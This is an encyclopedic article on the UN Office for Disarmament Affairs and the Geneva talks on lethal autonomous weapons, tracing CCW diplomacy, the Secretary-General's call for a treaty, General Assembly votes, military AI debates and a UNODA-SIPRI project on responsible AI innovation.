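# The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs and autonomous weapons diplomacy

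## The disarmament office and the autonomous weapons talks to 2022

The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) is the UN Secretariat department that helps governments negotiate limits on weapons and carry out the agreements they reach. Its work ranges from nuclear arsenals to ammunition stockpiles, and since 2014 has included international talks on autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. UN documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Izumi Nakamitsu, a Japanese UN official, has headed the office since 2017 as High Representative for Disarmament Affairs.

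The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. UNODA serves as the secretariat. Governments alone decide what the talks may produce, and they decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text by formally objecting. Under this rule, the talks produced eleven non-binding principles between 2014 and 2022 but no agreement to negotiate a treaty.

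An autonomous weapon differs from a remotely piloted drone in how its target is chosen. A drone pilot watches a screen, chooses a vehicle or a person, and fires. With an autonomous weapon, a commander chooses an area and a type of target. The weapon's software then compares what its sensors detect with a stored profile and attacks when they match. The commander may not know which object the weapon will strike, or exactly when. Some autonomous weapons are decades old, such as Israel's Harpy, which circles over an area until it detects a radar signal and then dives on the source.

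### What the office does and what it leaves to states

UNODA's mandate comes from the General Assembly, particularly the final document of its 1978 special session on disarmament. Nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction remain the office's primary concern, according to the United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025), and a small part of its staff works on autonomous weapons. A science and technology unit in the High Representative's office advises on autonomous weapons, outer space and information technology, and writes background notes. The Geneva branch handles the day-to-day work on the talks.

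Before a session, the Geneva staff circulate working papers, register delegations and process applications from observers. During the session, they sit beside the chair, advise on procedure and the substance of drafts, and keep track of what delegations have accepted. Afterwards, they issue the report. The number of documents is hard to predict. In 2024 the branch planned for 40 documents for CCW meetings, including those of the expert group on autonomous weapons, but handled 88. It serviced 36 three-hour CCW meetings that year and planned 46 for 2026, when CCW states were due to hold a Review Conference, a larger meeting that takes place about every five years.

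States set the expert group's mandate, approve its chair, fix the number of meeting days and adopt or reject the text. They also write the rules on attendance. *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, an overview from the Geneva-based digital policy observatory Digital Watch, describes the group as open to all CCW parties, states outside the convention, and international and non-governmental organisations. UNODA's staff apply the attendance rules. They can warn a chair that a proposal strays outside the mandate, or suggest wording that a reluctant delegation has tolerated elsewhere, but they cannot table proposals or override objections. When delegations reviewed the office's programme in May 2025, they praised its work and also wanted it to act impartially and strictly within the mandates they give it, according to the United Nations' *Draft report* (2025).

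Newcomers often confuse UNODA with UNIDIR, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, which is also in Geneva and also publishes on autonomous weapons. UNIDIR is a research institute with its own board of trustees, and its papers do not represent UNODA's positions. UNODA's proposed budget for 2026 included a $786,500 subsidy to the institute. The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026) describes efforts, under the UN's current reform programme, to coordinate the two bodies better while keeping the institute's research independent.

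### Staff and money

UNODA is small for an office with such a wide remit. The table shows its share of the UN's regular budget, which all member states fund through compulsory dues.

| | Posts | Regular budget |
|---|---|---|
| Approved for 2025 | 73 | $19.1 million |
| First proposal for 2026 (April 2025) | 75 | $20.4 million |
| Revised proposal for 2026 (September 2025) | 58 | $16.7 million |

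Under the April proposal, about $20.0 million from outside the regular budget, mainly voluntary contributions, would pay for another 51 posts. The Geneva work depends more on this outside money than the office as a whole does. In the programme that services the CCW and several other treaties and negotiations, the United Nations planned to fund nine posts from the regular budget and twenty from outside money.

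Facing a cash shortage, the Secretary-General asked most departments to reduce their 2026 requests by 15 to 20 per cent. In September 2025, the United Nations issued revised estimates that removed 17 posts from the disarmament proposal, three of which went to a shared administrative service. The plan also moved eight posts to cheaper duty stations.

On 30 December 2025 the General Assembly approved $3.45 billion for the UN as a whole, which the United Nations put at roughly $200 million above the revised proposal and about 7 per cent below the 2025 budget. The draft resolution, the United Nations' *Questions relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025), gives no total for disarmament. Its only line on disarmament approves the transfer of posts to Vienna. It saves named posts in several other departments but none in UNODA, so the office's final figure is probably close to the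 revised $16.7 million.

The regular budget pays for some of the people who run CCW meetings, but not for the meetings themselves. States that belong to the convention share those costs on a scale based on their UN dues, and states that attend as observers also contribute. The UN will not hold a session on credit, so a few governments in arrears can prevent it from taking place. UNODA can do little more than publish the accounts and send reminders.

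The expert group's first session, scheduled for 21 to 25 August 2017, did not take place because unpaid contributions, the largest of them Brazil's, had left too little money to hold it. No government had objected to the session. The group met for five days in November instead, which halved the year's work on a subject that several delegations called urgent.

### A convention made of protocols

The CCW is a framework convention whose main text contains general provisions on scope, membership and amendment, while five separate protocols contain the bans and restrictions. The protocols cover mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, explosive remnants of war, and weapons that injure with fragments invisible to X-rays. A state joins by accepting the convention and at least two protocols, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it.

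A treaty on autonomous weapons would most naturally take the form of a sixth protocol to the CCW. A government that dislikes a proposed protocol could let it pass and decline to join, but the consensus rule also lets it block the protocol, even for states that want it. Defenders of consensus reply that rules on weapons mean little without the main military powers, and that those powers stay in the talks because nobody can outvote them. The landmine ban of 1997 and the cluster munitions ban of 2008 lend support to both sides. Frustrated governments left the CCW to negotiate them and got strong treaties, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined. UNODA discussed the practice of consensus in a paper of its own in 2026.

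Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons prefer to cite the protocol on blinding lasers. In October 1995 CCW states agreed to ban the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army had used them on a large scale. The International Committee of the Red Cross had brought experts together on the subject from 1989, and campaigners had argued that deliberate blinding was cruel whatever its military use. The protocol shows that CCW states can ban a weapon early, by consensus, and largely on humanitarian grounds.

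The parallel with blinding lasers has limits. A blinding laser is a particular device with a particular effect, and the 1995 protocol could define it in one sentence. Autonomy is a way of operating that software can add to a missile, a drone, a gun turret or a submarine, and an inspector looking at the hardware might not be able to tell whether a human or a program chooses the targets. The laser ban also required armies to give up little. They kept their laser rangefinders and target designators, and the protocol expressly excludes blinding that occurs as a side effect of legitimate laser use. Above all, the United States dropped its resistance in the weeks before the final negotiation, once the Pentagon had decided that it could do without the weapon. Militaries expect much more from autonomy: faster reactions, operation under radio jamming and fewer soldiers at risk. The precedent is good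 evidence that consensus can produce a ban when the major powers have little to lose, but much weaker evidence that it can do so when they think they have a lot to lose.

### From the Human Rights Council to Geneva's arms experts

The subject reached the UN through its human rights bodies. In April 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who served as the UN's independent expert on extrajudicial killings, published a report to the Human Rights Council on what he called "lethal autonomous robotics". Heyns granted that machines might have some advantages, since they do not panic or seek revenge. But he doubted that they could tell civilians from combatants or weigh expected civilian harm against military gain, as international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) requires of an attacker. It was also unclear whether the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer would be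 held responsible for an unlawful killing. And governments might go to war more readily if they risked fewer of their own soldiers.

Heyns's more basic objection was that a machine should not hold the power of life and death over a human being, even if it followed the law perfectly. In his report, he asked states to declare national moratoria on testing, producing, transferring and using autonomous weapons until they had agreed on an international framework.

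No government followed that advice in full, but the report put the subject on the diplomatic agenda. In November 2013, on a French initiative, CCW states mandated their chair to hold an informal meeting of experts. This moved the subject from the Human Rights Council, which can adopt resolutions by majority vote and consider policing as well as war, to the CCW, which works by consensus and deals with armed conflict. The move therefore brought in the military powers and gave each of them a veto.

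Three informal meetings followed, in 2014 under a French chair and in 2015 and 2016 under a German one. Delegations could not negotiate at these meetings. They heard from roboticists, lawyers, ethicists and military officers, and argued about what the term "autonomous weapon" covered. A few states, including Pakistan and Cuba, already wanted a ban at the first meeting, while others thought it too early to regulate weapons that in their view did not yet exist. The meetings mainly produced a recommendation to continue in a more formal setting, and at the Fifth Review Conference in December 2016 states set up the Group of Governmental Experts. Despite its name, the group consists of state delegations, and any CCW party may take part.

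Campaigners and technologists tried to influence the delegations, both from outside the talks and as observers. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, began lobbying for a ban in 2013. Open letters from AI researchers in 2015 and from 116 founders of robotics and AI companies in 2017 gave it technical credibility. The second letter came out on the day the cancelled August session should have opened. During the November session that replaced it, campaigners screened *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional film in which swarms of palm-sized drones use facial recognition to hunt people.

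### The expert group and its eleven principles

Amandeep Singh Gill, then India's disarmament ambassador in Geneva, chaired the group in 2017 and 2018. Under him, the group collected statements that no delegation would oppose, without first agreeing on a definition. Agreeing on one would probably have taken all the available time, since states were already using definitions as a negotiating tool. China, for example, said in 2018 that it favoured a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons, but defined these so narrowly (as systems that nobody could switch off, among other traits) that the ban would have covered almost nothing any army planned to build.

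The group's first results were modest. In November 2017 it concluded that humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons, including any future autonomous ones, and that states remain responsible for the weapons they deploy. It added that its work should not hamper civilian research. In 2018 it turned these and similar points into a list of possible guiding principles. In 2019, under a chair from North Macedonia, it added a principle on the interaction between humans and machines, and the CCW's annual meeting endorsed all eleven principles that November.

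The two principles on humanitarian law are that it continues to apply and that states should consider how the new technologies might help them comply with it. The second reflects the United States' earlier argument that autonomous functions could make attacks more precise and so spare civilians.

The text is firmer on responsibility. Humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and the weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command. Under the principle added in 2019, human-machine interaction should ensure compliance with the law and can take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life.

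Three more principles deal with what states do before they field a weapon. States must determine whether international law would prohibit its use, a duty that parties to the 1977 additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions already had. They should also assess and reduce risks during design and testing, and consider hacking, theft by terrorists and proliferation. Under the last three principles, delegations should not speak of the technology as though it were human, any measures should not obstruct peaceful uses, and the CCW is an appropriate forum for the discussion.

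The principles were valuable, if only because Russia, the United States and China had accepted the same text as the states that wanted a ban. After 2019 it became hard for a government to claim that a machine's decision relieved its commanders of blame. But the principles neither prohibit nor define any weapon. States conduct their own weapons reviews, usually in secret, and no outside body checks them. The largest gap concerns the human role, since "human-machine interaction" could mean an operator who approves each strike or an engineer who set the target profile two years earlier. Digital Watch notes that the group, in the year it completed the principles, listed the type and degree of interaction among the questions that needed more work.

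The principles also did not address what to do next. In 2018 delegations had proposed four options: a binding treaty with prohibitions and regulations, a political declaration, further discussion of how existing law applies, and no new legal measures. They discussed the same four in 2019, when the group had seven days, down from ten in 2018, after Russia resisted a longer programme.

### The Sixth Review Conference and the result of 2022

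States wanted the group to recommend a "normative and operational framework" to the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, a phrase vague enough for every camp to accept. The pandemic then disrupted the meetings. The work planned for 2020 ended in April 2021 with a summary by the chair instead of a substantive report.

When states disagree, a chair and a secretariat can do little more than produce a chair's summary, which can set out where states might agree but doesn't commit them to anything. This one listed possible points of consensus, among them that a commander or operator should exercise judgement over the context in which a weapon operates, including through limits on the weapon itself. That went further than the 2019 principles. The group met again for three sessions in 2021 but could not even agree on how to reflect its own deliberations, and the points stayed in an annex under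 the chair's name.

The talks were still deadlocked when the Review Conference met. About thirty states had by then called for a ban, including Austria, Brazil, Chile and Pakistan, and a wider group favoured binding rules of some kind. Many of these states wanted to prohibit weapons that humans cannot adequately control or that target people, and to regulate the rest. Secretary-General António Guterres had also urged states since 2018 to ban such weapons, but he had no vote. Russia, the United States, India and Israel, among others, held that existing law was sufficient or that a treaty was premature. The United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct, while Russia saw little need for any new instrument. The conference could agree only that the expert group should continue in 2022, with ten days of meetings and no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

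Those meetings opened in March, less than two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and ended in July with a short report. The report's main substantive points were that a state bears international responsibility for its wrongful acts, including those involving autonomous weapons, and that the humans who plan and conduct attacks must comply with humanitarian law. No state had seriously disputed either point. Delegations' proposals still ranged from a binding instrument to no further legal measures, much as they had four years earlier.

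Each side had reasons to hold its position. Treaty supporters feared that a voluntary code would reduce the pressure for a treaty and become the final result. They regarded the 2019 principles as a first step, but had already seen them used to argue that enough had been done. Their opponents were developing the weapons, or expected their rivals to, and doubted that anyone could verify a ban on a feature of software. They also lost almost nothing by refusing, because the talks required consensus and failure to agree left in place the existing law, which they preferred.

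The states that wanted a treaty could have negotiated one outside Geneva, as the opponents of landmines had done. Most hesitated because a treaty without the leading military powers would mainly bind countries that had no autonomous weapons. They accepted another year in Geneva, and the group recommended that its work continue. The group did not start work on the "rolling text", a running draft of possible treaty elements, until 2024.

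## The Secretary-General's treaty call and the General Assembly reports, 2018 to 2026

António Guterres became Secretary-General in January 2017 and leaves office on 31 December 2026. For most of that time he has campaigned for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Meanwhile UNODA, whose head reports to him, has provided secretariat support for talks among states that disagree about whether to have a treaty.

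Guterres took a cautious position at first. In May 2018 he launched a disarmament programme, published as the United Nations' *An Agenda for Disarmament* (2019), in which he offered to help states work out new measures, political or legally binding, to keep humans in control of the use of force. He also advised armies to hold back from weapons of doubtful legality. He noted that some governments wanted a ban while others thought existing law sufficient, and either group could have accepted most of what he said.

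Six months later, Guterres took a side in a speech at a technology conference in Lisbon (*Machines with Power, Discretion to Take Human Life Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant*). He called for international law to ban machines that can take human lives at their own discretion. He thought they would make it harder to avoid escalation and to ensure respect for humanitarian law. He also doubted that treaties could govern most digital technology, because it changes faster than states can negotiate and ratify them, but weapons were one of his few exceptions.

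Guterres took this view to the expert group in March 2019, in a message that a UN official read out in Geneva. In *Machines Capable of Taking Lives without Human Involvement Are Unacceptable*, he repeated that the law should prohibit such machines. He acknowledged that some delegations wanted new law and others political guidelines, and left it to them to narrow their differences. He told them that he knew of no state or armed force in favour of fully autonomous weapons that could take human life. This was less encouraging than it sounded, because governments still disagreed about which weapons counted as fully autonomous.

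In July 2023, Guterres recommended in *A New Agenda for Peace*, a UN policy paper on conflict and security, that states conclude a legally binding instrument by 2026. He repeated the deadline that October in a joint appeal with Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The date was ambitious because the expert group had by then met for six years without a mandate to negotiate.

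### What Guterres wants banned and what he wants regulated

Guterres proposes two tiers of rules. In the 2023 policy paper, he asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and to regulate all others. Read strictly, this wording would ban only weapons that meet both conditions. The prohibition would then add little, because armies already may not lawfully use a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law.

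In the ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General*, Guterres and Spoljaric go further and ask states to prohibit weapons whose effects nobody can predict, such as those controlled by machine-learning software. They also describe the targeting of humans by machines as a moral line that states must not cross. For the remaining weapons, they want limits on where, when and for how long armies use them, on the types of target and on the scale of force, and they want a human to be able to supervise, intervene and switch the weapon off. These terms would probably still allow a ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles under an operator's supervision, but not a drone that searches for people with a trained image classifier.

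Their reasons are partly moral, but they also argue that leaders who expect fewer losses may go to war more readily. They disagree with governments that consider existing law sufficient. They accept that this law restricts every weapon, but argue that without a specific agreement each state can decide for itself how the general rules apply to autonomous weapons.

Guterres and Spoljaric renewed the appeal on 25 August 2026. The new text, published by the ICRC, calls for immediate negotiations and describes the November Review Conference as the clearest path to them. It no longer names a year for completing the negotiations. Keaten (2026), in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, noted that the appeal stopped short of a blanket ban and that the two organisations had not confirmed any battlefield use of autonomous weapons. Guterres was blunter at a 2026 UN meeting on AI governance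 in Geneva, where he spoke of "killer robots", as Common Dreams reported.

### How a Secretary-General's report is made

The opponents' replies appear in a report that Guterres submitted to the General Assembly in 2024 at states' request. Austria and 43 co-sponsors tabled the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, 78/241, in late 2023, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Next steps for treaty on killer robots laid out* (2024). The Assembly adopted it on 22 December, asking Guterres to collect governments' views on the humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical problems these weapons raise, and to invite views from international organisations, the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry.

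UNODA collected the replies for the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). On 1 February 2024 it sent every member and observer state a note verbale, a formal diplomatic letter, and wrote separately to the other groups. It reproduced the replies that arrived by 25 May in two annexes and promised to post later ones on its website. The body of the report summarizes the states' replies by subject, and Guterres then added six paragraphs of conclusions in the first person. The report is 179 pages long, of which the summary and conclusions take up about fifteen.

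Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the United Nations Secretary-General pursuant to Resolution 78/241* (2024) counted 91 replies, 58 of them from states, groups of states or international organisations. Human Rights Watch (2024) pointed out that the 58 covered more than 73 countries because several were joint. The other 33 came from the ICRC and civil society. The annexes contain no reply from a company, although the Assembly had invited industry to contribute.

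The summary attributes opinions to "many States" or "several States", or introduces them with "the view was expressed". It names no government and gives no totals. This protects UNODA from the charge of promoting one camp, but readers cannot tell how large each camp is without counting the replies in the annexes. The Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* reports that Stop Killer Robots counted them and found that 47 of the 58 supported some form of prohibition or regulation. It also lists China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as opposed to a treaty or undecided. The figure of 47 needs some care because it comes from a campaign for a treaty, and a government can favour "some form" of regulation without wanting a treaty.

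Some states that rejected a treaty considered existing humanitarian law sufficient. Others wanted states to agree on how that law applies before anyone drafted a new one, or preferred voluntary standards for responsible use. Some thought even rules of behaviour were premature. Opponents of a treaty also cited military benefits, such as greater precision and less danger to soldiers. Treaty supporters accepted voluntary measures only as a stopgap.

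States also disagreed about human control. Many considered it essential and said it requires an operator who understands the weapon and its surroundings, can limit its targets and where and for how long it operates, and can interrupt it. Others thought "meaningful human control" was an unhelpful standard, or doubted that one standard could suit every weapon. Several wanted to exclude air and missile defences that armies had used for decades, arguing that these are defensive and their software follows fixed rules. Several others wanted to ban any autonomous weapon designed to target people directly.

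States also disagreed about the forum. Those that preferred the CCW feared that parallel talks would split the work, while others valued the Assembly's wider membership.

In his conclusions, Guterres found "widespread recognition" that human control is essential to accountability and lawful conduct, and repeated his call for a treaty by 2026. A government can agree that humans must stay in control without supporting a treaty if it believes existing law already requires that control, which is roughly what the treaty sceptics had told UNODA. Guterres also urged the expert group to finish its mandate as soon as possible and suggested that states hold informal consultations on the report.

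### The New York consultations of May 2025

The Assembly took up that suggestion in December 2024. Its resolution 79/62, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), scheduled two days of consultations in New York, open to all member and observer states, international organisations, the ICRC and civil society, including scientists and industry.

The New York meeting put some states on a more equal footing than they had in Geneva. The CCW had 128 parties at the time, and more than sixty UN members remained outside it. Those states could already attend the Geneva talks as observers, but they had no say in decisions. Many small states also have few diplomats in Geneva. In New York every member state has a mission, and all of them could speak on equal terms, although the meeting had no power to decide anything.

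Delegates, academics and campaigners met on 12 and 13 May 2025 to examine the humanitarian and human rights risks of autonomous weapons, UN News (2025) reported. The General Assembly had asked for attention to matters that the expert group had not discussed in detail. One of these is human rights law, which applies to police forces as well as armies and sets stricter conditions on the use of force than humanitarian law does.

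The expert group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, briefed the meeting on the work in Geneva (*IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). His group had to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so its work could end in a treaty or in something weaker. He said the treaty call by Guterres and the ICRC's president "goes beyond our present mandate". He told delegates he would rather take extra time and bring everyone along than settle for a quick result with little support among militarily significant states. UN News described the meeting's goal as laying the groundwork for a binding agreement, although the Assembly had asked only for discussion in support of the expert group.

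### Majorities in New York, a veto in Geneva

The First Committee, which handles disarmament for the General Assembly, has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023. The figures come from Stop Killer Robots (2023) and its reports *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Those for 2026 come from Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

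| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

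The full Assembly confirmed the first three resolutions with 152, 166 and 164 votes in favour. Support has changed little, but the requests have grown stronger. In 2023 states asked for a report, and in 2024 for consultations. The 2025 resolution, 80/57, called on the expert group to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations. In 2026 the committee called on CCW states to advance to negotiations. The United States did not oppose the first two resolutions but voted against the third and fourth.

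These votes do not bind the CCW, because Assembly resolutions on disarmament are recommendations. The CCW still decides by consensus in Geneva. Four of the five states that voted no in 2026 are parties to the convention, and any one of them can block a proposal there even if the 163 states that voted yes support it.

The Assembly could instead start treaty negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 nuclear weapons ban. Guterres's 2018 disarmament programme suggested exploring processes started this way, but he has not pressed for one on autonomous weapons.

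### Military AI beyond autonomous weapons

Armies also use AI to sort surveillance images, plan repairs and recommend targets to officers. If a person makes the final decision to attack, such software largely falls outside the talks on autonomous weapons. The Assembly took up this wider subject in December 2024. In resolution 79/239, it affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI and asked Guterres to report on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons.

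UNODA followed the same procedure as the year before, this time allowing two months for replies, and Microsoft sent one. In the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), states described AI as a way to analyse intelligence faster and protect civilians better. They also worried about shorter decision times, excessive trust in software and errors in target selection. Some wanted a binding framework, while others wanted no new law for now. Several rejected the idea of norms for "responsible" use, saying it lacked consensus.

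Guterres recommended a dedicated UN process, but the Assembly agreed only to three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. Resolution 80/58, adopted by 167 votes to 5 in December 2025, scheduled the exchanges and asked UNODA for a written factual summary. UNODA organised them from 15 to 17 June 2026. Its agenda, *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), opened with the office's overview of the report and a recorded message from Nakamitsu. Klare (2026) described the exchanges as the first such gathering under UN auspices and noted that the United States stayed away. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) described them as the possible beginning of a permanent forum, but expected the great powers' reluctance to make this difficult.

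In the 2025 report, Guterres urged every nuclear-armed state to agree that humans, not machines, will make any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2025 he told the Security Council that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm" (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). Some of the powers that resist a treaty on autonomous weapons largely agree with him on this point. The United States, Britain and France made a similar commitment in 2022, and Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the principle in November 2024. They give up little by doing so, since no leader wants to hand over that authority. A harder problem is software that detects an apparent attack and recommends a response when a leader has only minutes to decide. A human would still give the order, but might have no time to question the advice.

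In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that Israel's army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often approved strikes after only a brief check. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described its systems as tools for analysts. Guterres said that the reports deeply troubled him and that algorithms should have no part in life-and-death decisions affecting whole families. In the 2025 report he raised concerns about human control and about AI's role in hostilities in densely populated areas, but did not name Gaza. The talks on autonomous weapons do not settle such cases, because an officer formally selects or approves the target.

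The Security Council has debated AI several times since July 2023, when Guterres repeated his 2026 deadline there, but it has not agreed on any rules for the military use of AI. Governments have separately held summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The Seoul summit's non-binding blueprint, REAIM (2024), calls for human control over actions critical to nuclear decisions and for "appropriate human involvement" in military AI generally. About sixty states endorsed it, including the United States but not China. In their replies to UNODA in 2025, some governments found such initiatives useful but worried that they fragmented the discussion and left out the views of states that did not take part.

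### Advocacy and the office's neutrality

The UN Charter lets a Secretary-General raise threats to peace and forbids him to take instructions from governments, but it does not require him to stay silent on matters that divide them. UNODA's staff have less freedom because they advise the chair of a group, and every delegation in it must be able to trust them.

In practice the campaign and the secretariat overlap. UNODA publicised the first joint appeal on its website in *United Nations Secretary-General and the President of the International Committee* (2023). In 2025 Nakamitsu told the UN's news service that the UN's position was that machines with the power to kill should be banned. Russian or American diplomats who hear a drafting suggestion from her staff therefore know which outcome the staff's superiors prefer.

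States' published objections mostly concern the treaty itself and the choice of forum, not how UNODA runs meetings. The request for impartiality in the May 2025 programme review covered the office's work as a whole. In resolution 79/62 the Assembly distinguished the 2024 report from the Secretary-General's advocacy, noting the report "with appreciation" but simply noting his repeated calls for a treaty. At a CCW meeting later that year many delegations welcomed the report, according to the United Nations, though some maintained that existing law was sufficient. States have also continued to give the office work. The factual summary they requested for the 2026 exchanges excluded the Secretary-General's conclusions, which is perhaps the simplest way to keep his advocacy separate from UNODA's record.

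The campaign has probably done the office little harm, mainly because opponents of a treaty have a veto and no need to fear the secretariat. It hasn't won them over either, and it may have harmed the debate. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2025) found that governments weigh many considerations they rarely voice in the talks, so the debate falsely appears to be a choice for or against negotiating a treaty. Demanding a treaty by a fixed year strengthens that impression. The date did give supporters a target, and in November 2023 CCW states asked the expert group to report in 2026, although the Review Conference was due that year anyway.

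In November 2026 states were still discussing whether to begin negotiations, so the deadline will pass without a treaty on the day Guterres's term ends. His successor will have to decide whether to set a new deadline.

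## The project with SIPRI for civilian AI developers, 2022 to 2025

The expert group in Geneva discusses weapons, but much of the software that could go into them begins in civilian companies and university laboratories. From 2023 UNODA and the research institute SIPRI ran a project to encourage AI developers and students to foresee how others might misuse their work and to reduce the danger before releasing it. Researchers call this practice responsible innovation.

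Drones are the clearest example of the problem. The Chinese company DJI, the market leader in commercial drones, opposes their use as weapons, yet armies have used them on a massive scale, notably in Ukraine. SIPRI's *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (2025) also gives examples from politics and crime. Days before Slovakia's 2023 election, an AI-generated recording spread online in which a pro-European candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that criminals had used its Claude model to steal personal data and demand ransoms.

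People have long used civilian products for violence, and SIPRI cites the Islamic State's use of Toyota pick-up trucks as an example. But AI reduces the skill an attacker needs and lets a few people do the work of many. It may also make new kinds of harm possible.

Few developers learn to think about how their work might cause harm. Science and engineering degrees rarely cover the subject, and the path from a theoretical paper to a weapon can be long. Doctoral students at the project's workshops told the organisers that they needed a good deal of imagination to see how their research might do harm.

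### Why a disarmament office turned to developers

No group of diplomats was responsible for addressing the conversion of civilian AI into weapons. The CCW talks and the REAIM summits dealt with military AI, while the negotiators of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on technology policy, left military uses out.

Developers also make choices earlier than diplomats do, deciding whether and in what form to publish a program perhaps years before a government considers restricting a weapon built with it. UNODA needed a funder and some willing universities to work with them, but not a consensus of CCW states.

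The European Union funded the project. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on Union support for the implementation of a project* (2022), adopted on 18 November, set aside €1,782,285.71 over three years, or just under €600,000 a year. The project therefore ran on voluntary money, like much of UNODA's Geneva work. UNODA was to carry it out with SIPRI's support.

EU governments wanted developers to understand how their choices about research and publication affect the risk of misuse. They also wanted UNODA and SIPRI to promote practical methods for reducing that risk, and to connect civilian work on responsible AI with arms control talks among states. The decision ruled out any new standards, principles or regulation. This probably spared UNODA complaints that it was making policy without a mandate from states, but it also limited the project to teaching and persuasion.

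### Workshops and meetings

UNODA and SIPRI planned four two-day workshops for master's and doctoral students in AI, robotics and related subjects. The figures come from UNODA's *Supporting AI practitioners in addressing critical risks* (2025) and the earlier announcements published with it.

| Student workshop | Participants | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Malmö, November 2023 | 24 | 17 |
| Tallinn, February 2024 | 18 | 13 |
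| Lisbon, June 2024 | 18 | 11 |
| Brussels, November 2024 | not given | not given |

The first three workshops reached 60 students. They came from Europe, China, India and Iran, and the Malmö group also included participants from the United States. Applicants for the Brussels workshop needed no background in ethics or security, and the project paid their travel costs. SIPRI counts five student workshops instead of four, perhaps because it includes a later meeting in New York.

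In Tallinn and Lisbon, the students carried out their own risk assessments and took part in red-team and blue-team exercises, in which one side looks for ways to misuse a system and the other tries to prevent it. These exercises suit engineers, who may find it easier to look for flaws in a particular design than to discuss peace and security in general.

UNODA and SIPRI also met people who could pass the lessons on. They held four roundtables with university teachers, including one in Lisbon in June 2024 on how to fit the subject into AI courses, and six closed-door roundtables for industry. Fifteen experts from companies, universities, civil society and government attended a two-day dialogue in September 2023, and more than 60 people came to an event held alongside the First Committee in October 2024. Kerstin Vignard, an analyst at Johns Hopkins University, said there that many researchers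 did not know that policymakers wanted to work with them.

UNODA, SIPRI and New York University held a two-day workshop in New York on 8 and 9 May 2025. On the first day, researchers, teachers and students discussed how to cover the risks of misuse in technical courses. On the second day, they met UN officials and diplomats, including Maritza Chan Valverde, the First Committee's chair, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology and a former chair of the Geneva expert group. The General Assembly's consultations on autonomous weapons opened in New York three days later.

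### The handbook and the method

The project's main teaching text is the *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Ovink and Palayer, 2025), which UNODA published in July 2025 as number 45 in its series of occasional papers. Vincent Boulanin and Jules Palayer of SIPRI and Charles Ovink of UNODA wrote it for teachers who want course material and for developers reading alone. It focuses on the diversion and misuse of civilian AI by "irresponsible actors". One chapter, UNODA's *The governance of AI and international peace and security* (2025), is 18 pages long, and the practical guide, UNODA's *Responsible innovation for peace and security* (2025), is 21.

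Boulanin and colleagues define responsible AI by six qualities. A system should be safe, meaning that it works as intended and its failures do limited damage, and secure against attack and misuse. It should let its users comply with the law, respect ethical standards, and produce accurate and predictable results. It should also meet a social need without using too many scarce resources. A product can have most of these qualities and still be dangerous if misused. Accurate, predictable navigation helps an attacker's drone as much as a farmer's, so a developer has to consider misuse separately from quality.

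In their 2025 study for SIPRI, the same three authors distinguish misuse from two other sources of harm. Accidental harm occurs when a system fails, or when it works as designed but has side effects, such as social media recommendation software deepening political divisions. Structural harm comes from the spread of AI through society, for example when it puts many people out of work or intensifies military rivalry between states.

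Their basic method for all three is to identify the risks, judge how serious they are, and then change the work accordingly. In *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, Righetti and Boulanin (2026) show how this could work for robotics. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, sat on the project's advisory board, and the same EU decision helped fund the paper.

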